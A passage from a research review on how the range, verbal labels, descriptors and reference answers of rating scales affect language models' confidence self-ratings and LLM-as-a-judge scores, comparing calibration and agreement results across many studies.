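| 0–50 | 51 | 11 | 46–50 | 48–50 |
| 0–100 | 101 | 21 | 91–100 | 96–100 |

On the two shortest ranges, only the top level ever counts as high confidence. A made-up example shows why this matters. Suppose a model's confidence takes only three values, which are distributed like this:

| | 90 | 95 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 20% | 40% | 40% |
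| Wrong answers | 50% | 40% | 10% |

A 0 to 20 scale can express 90, 95 and 100 as 18, 19 and 20, and the AUROC is 0.71. A 0 to 10 scale has no level for 95, so the model has to write 9 or 10. Either choice lowers the AUROC to 0.65 because more pairs of correct and wrong answers tie.

Meta-$d'$ depends heavily on how the model rounds 95. If it rounds up to 10, then 80 percent of correct answers and 50 percent of wrong ones pass the cut-off, and meta-$d'$ is 0.84. If it rounds down to 9, the shares are 40 and 10 percent, and meta-$d'$ is 1.03. This difference of 0.19, which comes from rounding alone, is more than twice the 0.08 difference between GPT-5.2's results on the 0 to 20 and 0 to 100 scales. Rounding could therefore partly explain the low scores for 0 to 5 and the middling ones for 0 to 10.

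The cut-off is a much weaker explanation for why the 0–20 scale did better than the 0–100 scale. Dividing ratings of 90, 95 and 100 by five gives 18, 19 and 20, and each pair is on the same side of both cut-offs. About 94 percent of GPT-5.2's ratings on the 0–100 scale were multiples of five, so the result would hardly have changed if the model had divided its usual ratings by five.

GPT-5.2 evidently preferred round numbers on both scales, and this changed which levels of confidence it expressed. On MMLU, 61.3 percent of its ratings on the 0 to 20 scale were 0, 5, 10, 15 or 20, which correspond to 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 percent. On the 0 to 100 scale, it rated 40.8 percent of its answers 95, so at most 59.2 percent could have been rated 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100.

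A shift of this kind can affect the measure without making the ratings better at separating right from wrong answers. *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* found that in people, both meta-$d'$ and the efficiency ratio rise with a general tendency toward high confidence, although the effect on the ratio was low to medium.

Another problem is that, for the three Llama models, part of the gain in the efficiency ratio comes from a smaller denominator. The denominator is $d'$, which can be recovered by dividing meta-$d'$ by the ratio, and it is supposed to represent the separation the model could achieve. For Llama 4 Scout, $d'$ is 2.00 on the 0 to 100 scale and 1.87 on the 0 to 20 scale, although accuracy was almost the same. Scout's meta-$d'$ rose only from 1.52 to 1.55. With the denominator held at 2.00, its ratio would have risen from 0.76 to about 0.78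 instead of 0.83. The same calculation cuts the gain by roughly half for Llama 3 8B and by somewhat less for Llama 4 Maverick. It makes little difference for the other four models.

### Calibration on the shorter scale

The 0 to 20 scale also had the lowest ECE for each of the six main models. Averaged across datasets, ECE fell from 0.08 to 0.05 for GPT-5.2 and from 0.17 to 0.15 for Qwen3-30B. But these figures use bins of equal width, and the gain nearly disappears when each bin holds the same number of answers. Dai and Wang compare the two methods on MMLU:

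| Model and bins | ECE on 0–100 | ECE on 0–20 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, equal width | 0.082 | 0.054 | 0.028 |
| GPT-5.2, equal numbers | 0.051 | 0.048 | 0.003 |
| Llama 4 Maverick, equal width | 0.115 | 0.082 | 0.033 |
| Llama 4 Maverick, equal numbers | 0.078 | 0.075 | 0.003 |

With equal-sized bins, the shorter scale improves calibration by less than half a percentage point. Equal-sized bins also have a weakness when many ratings tie, because they have to split answers with the same rating between bins. The Brier score would have avoided this problem, but the paper does not report it. The paper also gives no AUROC for the 0 to 20 scale, so it doesn't allow a clean comparison of either calibration or discrimination.

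The 0 to 20 scale still has a small advantage, but on a measure with known problems. That may justify trying it, since changing the range is easy. The disadvantage of the 0 to 5 scale is larger and more plausible, even if rounding exaggerates it. Dai and Wang conclude that so few levels can't capture meaningful differences in confidence.

Their best scale has 21 levels, whereas five to seven are usually recommended for people. They suggest that the difference arises because models' ratings depend on token frequencies, while people's depend on effort and fatigue. A simpler explanation may be that models use less of the scale than people do. The customers in Preston and Colman's study used the whole scale, with about a third giving overall ratings above 80 and another third giving 25 or less. Models give most of their self-ratings between 80 and 100 percent, where a 0 to 20 scale has five levels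 and a 0 to 5 scale has two. If we count only the levels a model is likely to use, the best number for models looks much like the best number for people.

### Judges on three ranges

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, recommend a much shorter range, though for models acting as judges. They had six models score material from six benchmarks on scales from 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. The tasks included rating the similarity of two sentences, the toxicity of a text, the quality of a summary and the truthfulness of an answer. Twelve graduate students scored 150 of the items on all three scales, in sessions about a week or more apart.

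The main measure was the absolute-agreement ICC between the students' and the models' average scores. The table also shows the reliability of each group's average, which is high when the group's members agree with each other.

| Range | Agreement between students and models | Reliability of students' average | Reliability of models' average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.853 | 0.957 | 0.944 |
| 0–10 | 0.805 | 0.941 | 0.950 |
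| 0–100 | 0.840 | 0.953 | 0.947 |

Agreement was highest on the 0 to 5 scale and lowest on the 0 to 10 scale. The ICC for 0 to 5 was only 0.013 higher than for 0 to 100. With 150 items, an ICC of about 0.85 is uncertain by roughly 0.04 or 0.05 either way. Comparisons between scales are somewhat more precise because all the scales were used on the same items, but Li and colleagues give no uncertainty intervals for the differences.

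The 0 to 5 scale had the highest agreement on four of the six benchmarks, while 0 to 100 was best for sentence similarity and 0 to 10 for MT-Bench, the test of chat responses. Among the judges, 0 to 5 had the highest agreement for DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen3-32B and GPT-4o, although its lead over 0 to 100 for GPT-4o was only 0.006. The two scales tied for Llama 3.3 70B, while 0 to 100 was slightly ahead for Gemini 2.5 Flash and ahead by about 0.05 for Mistral 7B.

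The poor result for 0 to 10 may have more to do with the students than with the models. The models' average was most reliable on that scale. The six male students agreed with one another less on 0 to 10 (an ICC of 0.836) than on 0 to 5 (0.904) or 0 to 100 (0.898), while the six female students were almost as consistent on 0 to 10 as on 0 to 5. Agreement between the men and the models also fell on 0 to 10, to 0.751. A range that confuses some human raters will score badly in this design even if models handle it well.

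Li and colleagues allowed fractions on every scale to separate the effect of the numeric range from the effect of having few levels. A judge that answers in tenths has 51 possible scores between 0 and 5, as many as one that gives whole numbers from 0 to 50. The good result for the 0 to 5 scale is therefore no evidence that six levels are enough.

### Agreement across scales

If a judge first formed an opinion and then converted it to the scale the prompt asked for, its scores should match after rescaling. Li and colleagues tested this on the complete benchmarks, which total 5,497 items. The intraclass correlation (ICC) across the three scales was around 0.95 on sentence similarity, toxicity and moral choices. On MT-Bench it averaged 0.74, with a low of 0.48 for Mistral 7B. It varied similarly on summaries, from 0.60 for Mistral 7B to about 0.90 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

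Scores on open-ended tasks are thus hard to compare when studies use different scales, but it is less certain how much of the disagreement the scale causes. The judges ran at a temperature of 1, so their scores would have varied somewhat even on a repeated prompt. The study did not repeat prompts to measure this variation, and *Rating Roulette* found considerable disagreement between identical runs on the same benchmark. Randomness could explain part of the lower agreement on open-ended tasks, since it is likely to be greater where the right score is less clear.

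Adding levels also doesn't guarantee that a judge will use them. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tested 12 judges on 5,000 prompts and their responses, using scales of 1 to 5 and 1 to 10. Scores crowded near the top and often tied. In 50.1 percent of cases on the 1 to 5 scale, Llama 70B gave the response that GPT-4 preferred a higher score than the other response. InternLM2.5 20B did so in 16.9 percent. These figures count ties as failures, so a low figure doesn't mean that the judge usually preferred the other response.

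### Why the recommended ranges differ

The recommendations of 0 to 20 and 0 to 5 are compatible because the two studies measure different things. Li and colleagues score a judge by how closely its scores match people's. A range can therefore do well by bringing the models' average closer to the students' average, even if it doesn't improve the order of the items. Dai and Wang score a model by whether it rates its correct answers higher than its wrong ones, without using human opinions. A uniform shift in ratings affects their measure only if it moves some ratings across the cut-off.

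The raters also need different parts of the scale. A judge may see anything from a terrible summary to an excellent one, and six evenly spaced levels cover that range fairly well, but a model rating its own answers mostly has to distinguish between degrees of high confidence. For this, the evidence favors a scale of 0 to 20 over one of 0 to 5 if the levels are unlabeled whole numbers.

This is weaker evidence against a five-level rubric than it may seem. A numeric scale with only its ends labeled implies equal steps, so a 0 to 5 scale has nothing between 80 and 100 percent. A rubric can define its levels unevenly, for example with one level for "more likely right than wrong" and three for different degrees of near-certainty. Whether models would use those levels as intended depends on how they interpret the words.

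## Verbal labels in place of numbers

People tend to express uncertainty in words, so a model's training text should contain phrases like "probably" and "I'm fairly sure" far more often than "73 percent". A model may therefore use these words more accurately than it uses numbers. *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues* (Marashian, Palmer and von der Wense, 2026) took this idea from earlier work and tested it on machine translation. The results depend heavily on the measure.

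Verbal labels remove the habitual 95s and 100s, but models also use some words habitually. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson et al., 2025) compared how often percentages and expressions of certainty appear in several collections of text, including newspapers, books and scientific papers, with how often commercial models used them when answering questions. The rank correlations ranged from 0.33 to 0.53 for words and from 0.06 to 0.47 for numbers. The models matched the frequencies in these texts at least as closely with words as with numbers, although nobody outside the companies knows whether the texts were in the training data.

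A rubric limits the problem by giving the model a fixed list of labels, but some will still be more familiar than others. Training may also make models less likely to choose labels that express doubt. Ulmer and colleagues describe an experiment on reward models, which score a chat model's answers during training. The reward models scored plain statements higher than statements with words of certainty, and gave negative scores to statements with words of doubt.

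### What the words mean to people

People disagree widely about what some of these words mean. Ulmer and colleagues cite studies in which "possible" stood for anything from 17 to 89 percent, with an average of 42. People also take the same word to mean a higher probability when the event is common or its consequences are serious. They interpret "likely" and "unlikely" more consistently, and according to *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, standard scales in medicine and intelligence work use both.

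In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) found that readers disagree about how much confidence a sentence expresses. They collected 10,000 sentences that gave an answer with some degree of doubt, and five crowd workers scored the confidence of each sentence from 0 to 100. The researchers kept only the scores within one standard deviation of the average that a group of reliable workers gave to sentences of that kind. If everyone had read the sentences as the reliable workers did, about two thirds of the scores should have passed, but only 12,762 of 50,000 passed. Carelessness explains part of the loss, since some workers gave 100 to sentences that declined to answer. But Tao and colleagues accept that readers can reasonably differ, and they consider both 30 and 70 percent defensible for "I believe the answer is apple".

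Verbal labels are easier to interpret on a rating scale than in a sentence because the scale lists them in order. A rater who is unsure what "fairly certain" means can at least see which labels are above and below it. The studies in the previous section cannot show whether labeling every point makes human ratings more reliable, because Preston and Colman's customers and Tekin and Roediger's students used scales with labels only at the ends.

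### What the words mean to models

Models interpret probability words much as people do. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, 19 models each translated 11 expressions into numbers from 0 to 100, ten times per expression. On average, the models put the expressions in the same order as people do, and they agreed almost perfectly on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". They gave most of the other expressions somewhat higher numbers than people give them. The largest difference was for "possible", which averaged about 51 among models and 37 in the human studies.

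The models were much less consistent when they had to turn a random number into a phrase and then, in a separate prompt, the phrase back into a number. The average difference between the two numbers ranged from 4.5 points for GPT-5.5 to 27.7 for Llama 3 8B. A model that always returned 50 would have been off by 25 points on average, and four of the 19 models did worse than that. Some models also used different phrases for the same number. Gemma 4 8B used about three different phrases across five attempts.

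A model that interprets "likely" correctly may still not use the word when it has a likely answer. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026) examined this in 13 models on 11 datasets. The models answered questions in sentences, with at most one hedge (an expression of doubt) per sentence. Liu and Cohan then put the same question to the model several more times and recorded the share of new answers that did not contradict the sentence. The average share for all sentences containing "I think" measures the confidence that "I think" expresses for that model on that dataset.

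Liu and Cohan used the averages to predict how consistent answers to new questions would be. The predictions were good within a dataset, where the typical error was between 0.08 and 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. On other datasets, the error rose to between 0.12 and 0.29. Even a low error is less impressive because the hedges stood for similar levels of confidence. Gemini 3 Flash had an error of only 0.13 across datasets, but its hedges differed so little that nearly all of them could have been assigned the same number.

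Most models seemed to rank their expressions in a stable order across datasets, in large part because Liu and Cohan counted sentences with no hedge as an expression too. When they left those sentences out, the average rank correlation between datasets fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. These models could distinguish "sure" from "not sure", but they ranked degrees of doubt differently from one dataset to the next.

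This suggests that a rubric with seven labels may give only two or three usable levels. The evidence is indirect because the models chose their own expressions instead of picking from an ordered list. Liu and Cohan's results also concern consistency rather than correctness, since a model's repeated answers can agree and still be wrong.

### Early comparisons with numbers

*Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) compared labels and numbers in five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. The questions came from TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and SciQ, a set of science exam questions. Each model gave its best answer and rated that answer with either a probability from 0.0 to 1.0 or a phrase from a list that ran from "Almost certain" to "Almost no chance".

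Tian and colleagues turned the phrases into probabilities in two ways. The first used a survey of 123 people about what the phrases meant to them. The second used the model's accuracy when it used each phrase on a separate set of questions. The table shows the results for GPT-4.

| Dataset and measure | Numbers | Labels, survey values | Labels, fitted values |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, ECE | 0.024 | 0.051 | 0.056 |
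| SciQ, ECE | 0.201 | 0.148 | 0.028 |
| TruthfulQA, ECE | 0.350 | 0.241 | 0.082 |
| TriviaQA, AUC | 0.937 | 0.931 | 0.927 |
| SciQ, AUC | 0.843 | 0.835 | 0.828 |
| TruthfulQA, AUC | 0.622 | 0.651 | 0.632 |

The AUC here, unlike the AUROC in earlier sections, summarizes how accurate the remaining answers are as the analyst discards more of the lowest-confidence answers. It increases with better ranking, but also with higher overall accuracy.

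Tian and colleagues concluded that models express uncertainty with numbers "as well or better than with words", which surprised them because language models had long had trouble with numbers. Their results were mixed when the model gave a single answer. With the survey values, labels had the lower ECE in eight of the 15 model-dataset combinations, while numbers had the higher AUC in 11. Numbers were much better calibrated when the model listed several possible answers with a probability for each, but Tian and colleagues did not test labels that way. Since the models gave the answer and the rating together, some of the AUC differences may come from changes in the answers.

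In the SciQ results, calibration depends heavily on the numeric values assigned to the labels. Replacing the survey values with fitted ones cut GPT-4's ECE by 0.120, more than twice the 0.053 difference between numbers and labels. GPT-4's ratings were the same in both cases, and the AUC barely changed. A later section covers how to fit these values.

In a more recent study, Tao and colleagues compare numeric scores with free hedging, where a model expresses doubt in its answer in its own words instead of choosing from a list of levels. A small language model, trained on some of the crowd workers' scores, converted the hedges into numbers. On SimpleQA, when the prompt told models to hedge if they were unsure, hedging had a lower ECE than numeric scores for seven of ten models. The AUROCs varied widely. Hedging scored 0.53 for GPT-5, compared with 0.72 for numeric scores, but 0.82 for Claude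 Sonnet 4, compared with 0.49.

GPT-5 mini answers only about 20 percent of SimpleQA questions correctly. When most answers are wrong, anything that lowers an overconfident model's ratings will improve its ECE, even if the ratings don't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The two most direct comparisons of labels with numbers have a similar problem.

### Confidence in translated words

Marashian and colleagues used translations from English into Czech, Hindi, Japanese, Russian and Chinese by two open models, Aya23 and Llama 3 70B. Human annotators had already marked the errors. The researchers asked each model, one word at a time, how confident it was in its own translation. The prompt attributed the translation only to "an LLM", so the task was somewhere between self-rating and judging.

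In one version, the model gave a number from 0.0 to 1.0. In the other, it replied with a letter to choose one of six labels from "very certain" to "very uncertain", which the researchers scored as 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0. They calculated the results over tokens, giving each token the rating of its word.

| Format | Aya23: ECE | Aya23: F1 | Aya23: AUROC | Llama 3: ECE | Llama 3: F1 | Llama 3: AUROC |
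|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number from 0 to 1 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.62 |
| Six labels | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.59 |
| "Very certain" every time (calculated) | 0.04 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0 | 0.50 |

The F1 score measures how well low ratings pick out errors. It combines the share of flagged tokens that are wrong with the share of wrong tokens that are flagged, and a higher score is better. Labels look more than twice as good as numbers by ECE, but by F1 they are slightly worse for Aya23 and about equal for Llama 3.

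The last row comes from the share of wrong tokens, which follows from the study's random baseline. If a share *p* of tokens is wrong and a method flags the same share at random, a share *p* of its flags will be correct and it will catch a share *p* of the errors, so its F1 score will also be *p*. The random baseline scored 0.04 for Aya23 and 0.06 for Llama 3, so roughly 4 and 6 percent of the tokens were wrong.

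A model that answered "very certain" every time would therefore have an ECE of 0.04 or 0.06, lower than either format actually achieved, but would identify none of its errors. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a constant rating equal to the overall accuracy would bring the ECE to zero.

When about 95 percent of tokens are correct, the format with the higher ratings will usually have the lower ECE. The numeric prompt probably kept ratings low in two ways. Under it, the model had to give "0.8 or above" if it was certain, whereas the top label counted as 1. The model also had to mark down even an understandable phrase if a more precise or natural one was possible, which was a stricter standard than in the label prompt, where the question was about errors, including minor ones.

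Aya23's ratings fit this explanation. About 97 percent of them were multiples of 0.2, but only 16 percent were exactly 0 or 1. Even if all of that 16 percent were 1 and every other rating were as high as these figures allow, the average would be about 0.84, which is 0.12 below the share of correct tokens. The ECE cannot be smaller than this gap, so giving so few ratings of 1 was enough to make Aya23's numeric ECE at least as high as the ECE of its labels.

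AUROC, which does not depend on whether ratings are too low overall, was higher for numbers with both models in all five languages. Having more levels to choose from can't explain much of this advantage for Aya23, because nearly all its numbers fell on the six values that the labels stood for. When Marashian and colleagues asked about tokens instead of whole words, labels again had the lower ECE and numbers the higher AUROC for both models. The difference in strictness could also have affected the AUROCs, so the experiment doesn't establish that numbers are better in general, but it does count against the idea that models are better at using words than numbers.

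### Confidence in multiple-choice options

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared percentages with labels on MMLU before their experiment on answer ownership. They used seven labels, from "very low" to "very high". Here too, the models rated each of a question's four options in turn as if it were their own answer. The table gives the results for the chat versions of the six open models.

| Model | ECE, percentages | ECE, labels | Brier score, percentages | Brier score, labels |
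|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.68 | 0.46 | 0.65 | 0.38 |

Labels had lower ECE than numeric scores for every model except Llama 3.1 70B. The same was true of the models' base versions, which had not been trained as chat assistants, so the pattern does not come from that training.

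Here only one option in four is correct, so the best constant rating is 25 percent, and constant ratings above that score better the closer they are to it. A model that always answered "medium" would have an ECE of 0.25 and a Brier score of 0.25. All 12 ECEs in the table are worse than that, and only Llama 3.1 70B's percentages match the Brier score.

Labels lower the ratings partly because of the values assigned to them. The second-highest label, "high", counts as 0.83, while a model asked for a percentage might well give 95. Rating every option 95 percent would produce an ECE of 0.70, and rating every option "high" would produce an ECE of 0.58. The reported ECE for Gemma 3 4B is 0.71 with percentages and 0.55 with labels. About three quarters of this apparent improvement could come from counting "high" as 0.83, even if the labels separated right from wrong options no better than the percentages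 did.

Lower ratings may still help a user who takes "high" to mean less than 95 percent, but people interpret such words differently, so the benefit would depend on the user.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues do not report AUROC, but their two measures together give a partial test of discrimination. If a model's ratings have nothing to do with which options are correct, its Brier score cannot be lower than a certain minimum:

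$$\mathrm{BS} \ge \mathrm{ECE}^2 + 0.25 \times 0.75$$

The last term is the variance of the outcomes when one option in four is correct. A Brier score well below the minimum shows that the ratings distinguish right options from wrong ones.

Llama 3.1 70B's percentages score 0.250 against a minimum of 0.359, and its labels score 0.382 against a minimum of 0.391. The other five models score within 0.02 of the minimum in both formats. They may still have some ability to tell the options apart, because uneven miscalibration raises the Brier score and can hide this ability. But only Llama 3.1 70B's percentages clearly pass this test, and it is the only model whose calibration got worse with labels.

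The researchers also calculated each rating rather than taking what the model wrote. They took the log probability of each label or percentage, subtracted its log probability without the question, and picked the reply with the highest result. This adjustment is meant to stop models from favoring short labels. It should also weaken their preference for familiar numbers, so the percentages in this experiment may differ from those the same models would write in a chat.

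### When words and numbers give the same ratings

Bhattacharyya and colleagues checked whether a verbal scale changes self-ratings. In their main experiments, models did a task and then rated their confidence in the result from 1 to 10. For the check, they repeated a small set of tasks with four models and replaced the numbers with ten phrases, from "not at all" to "completely / to the fullest extent". They then converted the phrases back to numbers and calculated the absolute-agreement ICC between the two sets of ratings.

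| Model | Numbers and phrases | Confidence rated alone and with six other qualities |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 mini | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Qwen3 30B (reasoning) | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.78 | 0.90 |

The last column shows the agreement between two numeric versions of the prompt, one that asked only for confidence and one that also asked for ratings of effort, ability and four other qualities. For GPT-5.2 mini and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, switching from numbers to phrases changed the ratings barely more than adding the other questions did. For Llama 3.3 70B, it changed them noticeably more. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) similarly finds that larger models give steadier ratings across prompts that ask for a probability, a number from 0 to 10 or a verbal expression.

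These high ICCs contrast with Kumaran's results, where the rank correlation between labels and a 0 to 100 score never exceeded 0.51. The studies differ in their models, tasks and measures, but the scales may also explain part of the contrast. Bhattacharyya and colleagues matched ten phrases to ten numbers, and the order of phrases such as "to a large extent" and "to a very large extent" is clear. Kumaran compared 101 numbers with ten labels, some of which were hard to put in order.

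Bhattacharyya and colleagues did not test whether the phrases predicted correct answers better than the numbers. They kept the numeric scale for their main experiments because of Tian and colleagues' earlier finding, although that finding shows no clear calibration advantage for numbers when a model offers a single answer. If a strong model gives nearly the same ratings in both formats, the two will separate correct from incorrect answers about equally well, and any difference in ECE will depend largely on the values assigned to the labels. Phrases like "to a large extent" also leave the model to decide what justifies each level, while a fuller description could specify this.

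## Descriptions, criteria and reference answers attached to the levels

Employers faced the problem of vague rating levels long before anyone asked a language model to rate itself. If an appraisal form offers only "fair", "good" and "excellent", two supervisors can rate the same employee differently because they have different standards. Industrial psychologists tried describing what each level looks like in practice, and spent decades testing whether the descriptions helped.

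### Behaviorally anchored rating scales

According to the National Research Council's *Pay for Performance* (1991), many scholars thought early forms produced unreliable and overly generous ratings because they gave raters so little guidance. In 1963, Patricia Smith and L. M. Kendall published an alternative, the behaviorally anchored rating scale, which places examples of actual behavior beside the levels.

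To build a behaviorally anchored rating scale, people who know the job first collect examples of unusually good and bad work and group them by aspect of the job, such as planning. Another group then sorts the same examples without seeing the original grouping, and the developers drop any example that the two groups place differently. Next, experts rate how effective the behavior in each remaining example is, and the developers drop the examples on which the experts disagree. The finished scale usually has five to nine levels. The process can take a lot of work. One project that used the same method of collecting examples, for military officers, analyzed more than 3,000 of them.

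The benefits were small. In *Behavior-Based Versus Trait-Oriented Performance Ratings* (1975), 23 US Navy officers rated their subordinates on scales with behavioral descriptors and on scales that defined the same qualities without descriptors. This comparison isolates the effect of the descriptors, and the scales that had them did somewhat better on three of four measures.

A scale can lose this advantage in a new workplace. *A View of What Can Happen When Behavioral Expectation Scales are Developed* compared a Smith and Kendall scale brought in from another workplace with a simpler numeric one. Raters agreed with each other slightly more on the Smith and Kendall scale and felt more confident in their ratings, but ratings on the numeric scale were less lenient and separated good employees from bad ones better. The paper suggests that the descriptors worked less well because the new raters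 had not helped to write them, or because some did not fit the new setting. A language model given a rubric in a prompt is in much the same position, since it did not help to write the descriptors and they may not fit its task.

In 1980, Frank Landy and James Farr reviewed the research on many rating formats and found, in the words of *When Rating Format Induces Different Rating*, "no unequivocal evidence favoring one rating format over others". They called for a moratorium on further studies of rating formats, although both had helped to develop behavior-based scales. Later reviews were not much more favorable. *Background to the Debate*, by Pulakos, introduces a debate in which Colquitt, Murphy and Ollander-Krane say that users may accept behavior-based scales more readily, but that there is little evidence that these scales produce more reliable, valid or useful ratings. They think supervisors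 mostly know how to rate accurately but have reasons not to, which better descriptions cannot change.

Gorman (2021) objects that the case against formats rested almost entirely on supposed rating errors, such as leniency, which are poor indicators of a rating's quality. Gorman adds that Landy lifted the moratorium in 2009. Colquitt, Murphy and Ollander-Krane accept the point about rating errors. A manager who gives higher ratings than another may be lenient or may have better staff, and often nobody can find out which. Self-ratings of factual answers don't have this problem, since a researcher can check whether the answers with high ratings were correct.

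### Removing a judge's rubric piece by piece

Language models make it easier to test each part of a rubric, because the same judge can regrade the same answer with that part removed. Lin (2026) did this in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, using open-ended questions from Taiwanese national exams. The judges were GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, each at low, medium and high reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model reasons before replying. These six configurations also wrote six of the eight answer sheets. Of the other two, one contained the official answers and the other was blank.

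With full rubrics, changing a judge's reasoning effort moved its average score across 24 questions by at most 0.006 of full marks. Lin then had all six judges regrade the eight sheets under two conditions, using only the 12 questions whose rubrics had several criteria or at least three levels. In one condition, the judges saw the official answer but no criteria or levels. In the other, they saw only the question and the answer to be graded.

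| What the judge received | ICC between judges | Rise in scores | Spread between answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria, levels and official answer | 0.880 | – | 100% |
| Official answer only | 0.888 | 0.016 | 114% |
| Neither | 0.628 | 0.074 | 68% |

The ICC covers the six sheets that models wrote. Scores are shares of full marks. The last column shows how far apart the judges placed the six models' answers, relative to the full rubric. Each value is the median over the five questions on which the answers clearly differed.

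Removing the criteria and levels made almost no difference. The average gap between the most and least generous judges grew a little, from 0.122 to 0.145, but reliability did not fall. Removing the official answer as well made the judges less reliable, more generous and less able to tell the answers apart.

Removing the official answer hurt grading more on some questions than on others. On the mathematics question and one civics question, which judges could answer for themselves, the spread between answers stayed at 108 and 102 percent of its original size. On questions that judges could check only against the official answer, it shrank to between 30 and 36 percent. Reasoning effort also began to matter. Without the official answer, GPT-5.6 Luna's scores differed from the full-rubric consensus by an average of 0.143 at low effort and 0.114 at high effort. Lin concludes that without the answer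 key, a judge has to answer the question in order to grade it.

The evidence that descriptors are redundant is weaker than the evidence that official answers matter. Three of the 12 questions (two Chinese writing tasks and an English essay) have no official answer, so the two reduced conditions were identical for them, and only the other nine questions can be used to compare descriptors with official answers. For short exam questions, the official answer already shows what a complete answer contains, so the written criteria may largely repeat it.

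The six models' essays scored within 0.04 of one another whether the judges had a 26-level rubric or no guidance, although descriptors might be expected to help most with essays, where nothing else defines good work. Lin notes that the essays may have been equally good, or the judges may have been unable to tell them apart. Only human graders could settle this, according to Lin. There were also so few questions that the ICCs of 0.880 and 0.888 don't rule out a modest effect in either direction. The drop to 0.628 is harder to dismiss, because the higher scores, the narrower spread and the exceptions for solvable questions all fit Lin's explanation.

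### Yes-or-no criteria and partial credit

Rubrics for long reports often have no official answer to include, so the rubric's author has to rely on criteria. For *RESEARCHRUBRICS*, Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had experts write 2,593 criteria covering 101 research tasks. One such criterion is whether a report compares two products and recommends one. Three models judged whether reports from commercial research systems satisfied, partially satisfied or did not satisfy each criterion, and nine experts did the same for 303 reports.

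Agreement was much higher with two levels than with three. Across the three judges and three research systems, macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for each possible verdict) ranged from 0.717 to 0.760 with two levels and from 0.527 to 0.567 with three. Sharma and colleagues conclude that partial credit adds ambiguity without helping to distinguish good reports from bad ones.

The way the comparison was made favors two levels. The researchers produced the two-level results by counting "partially satisfied" as "not satisfied" rather than asking for separate yes-or-no verdicts, which removes every disagreement between those two verdicts. A judge that picked at random would also score higher with two levels (0.50) than with three (0.33) if all verdicts were equally common. That difference of 0.17 is nearly as large as the average difference of 0.19 between the two sets of results.

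Two levels probably retain some advantage. On a scale where 0 is the level of guessing and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement averages about 0.46 for two levels and 0.32 for three, although these values depend on how common each verdict was. But three-level verdicts record partial credit, which yes-or-no verdicts lose, and researchers can still merge them into two levels later. The loss would be serious for self-ratings, because if a model rates its answers only "right" or "wrong", there is no way to rank the ones it rates right.

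The same study tested the wording of the criteria. Adding a few short examples to each criterion raised agreement with the experts by 0.012 to 0.036. Having a language model expand the criteria with extra qualifiers and examples lowered it by 0.150 to 0.216, leaving two-level agreement at 0.508 to 0.564, not far above guessing. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the rewriting shifted the meaning and emphasis of the criteria. A judge that follows a changed criterion will disagree with experts who applied the original, so the result is evidence against changing the criteria more than against long descriptions.

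Plain wording may help too, though the evidence is slight. Vera Pichardo (2026), in *Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data*, used text-embedding software to match written survey responses to the most similar of five descriptors. Everyday descriptions such as "nothing worked right and I regret using this" produced the expected rating 29 percentage points more often than formal survey language. The pilot had only 17 cases, so the difference is about five responses. A model rating its own answer also does not choose a level by this kind of text matching.

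### Levels that judges avoid

Even when every level has a description, models may use some levels too rarely. In *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026) asked models to score drawings from a screening test for cognitive impairment, in which patients draw a clock showing ten past eleven. The rubric describes six levels, from 0 for a drawing that is not recognizable as a clock to 5 for an accurate one. Human scorers placed about 100 of the 597 drawings at each level.

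GPT-5 gave a 1 to 57 of the 97 drawings that people had scored 0. Of the 100 drawings that people had scored 5, it gave a 4 to 60 and the correct 5 to only 22. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet showed the same pattern more strongly. The researchers then added 30 scored drawings, five for each level, to GPT-5's prompt. In a separate test, they removed the medical terms from the prompt in case these made the model cautious.

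| Prompt for GPT-5 | Drawings at level 0 scored correctly | Drawings at level 5 scored correctly | Average error in levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric only | 35% | 22% | 0.67 |
| Rubric and 30 scored drawings | 41% | 52% | 0.56 |
| Rubric without medical terms | 37% | 5% | 0.82 |

Some errors toward the middle are inevitable, since a rater who misjudges a 0 can only score it too high. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared GPT-5 with an image classifier trained on scored drawings. GPT-5 erred toward the middle on 34.0 percent of drawings and the classifier on 25.6 percent. GPT-5 does make more of these errors, but the difference is smaller than the results for the two end levels suggest.

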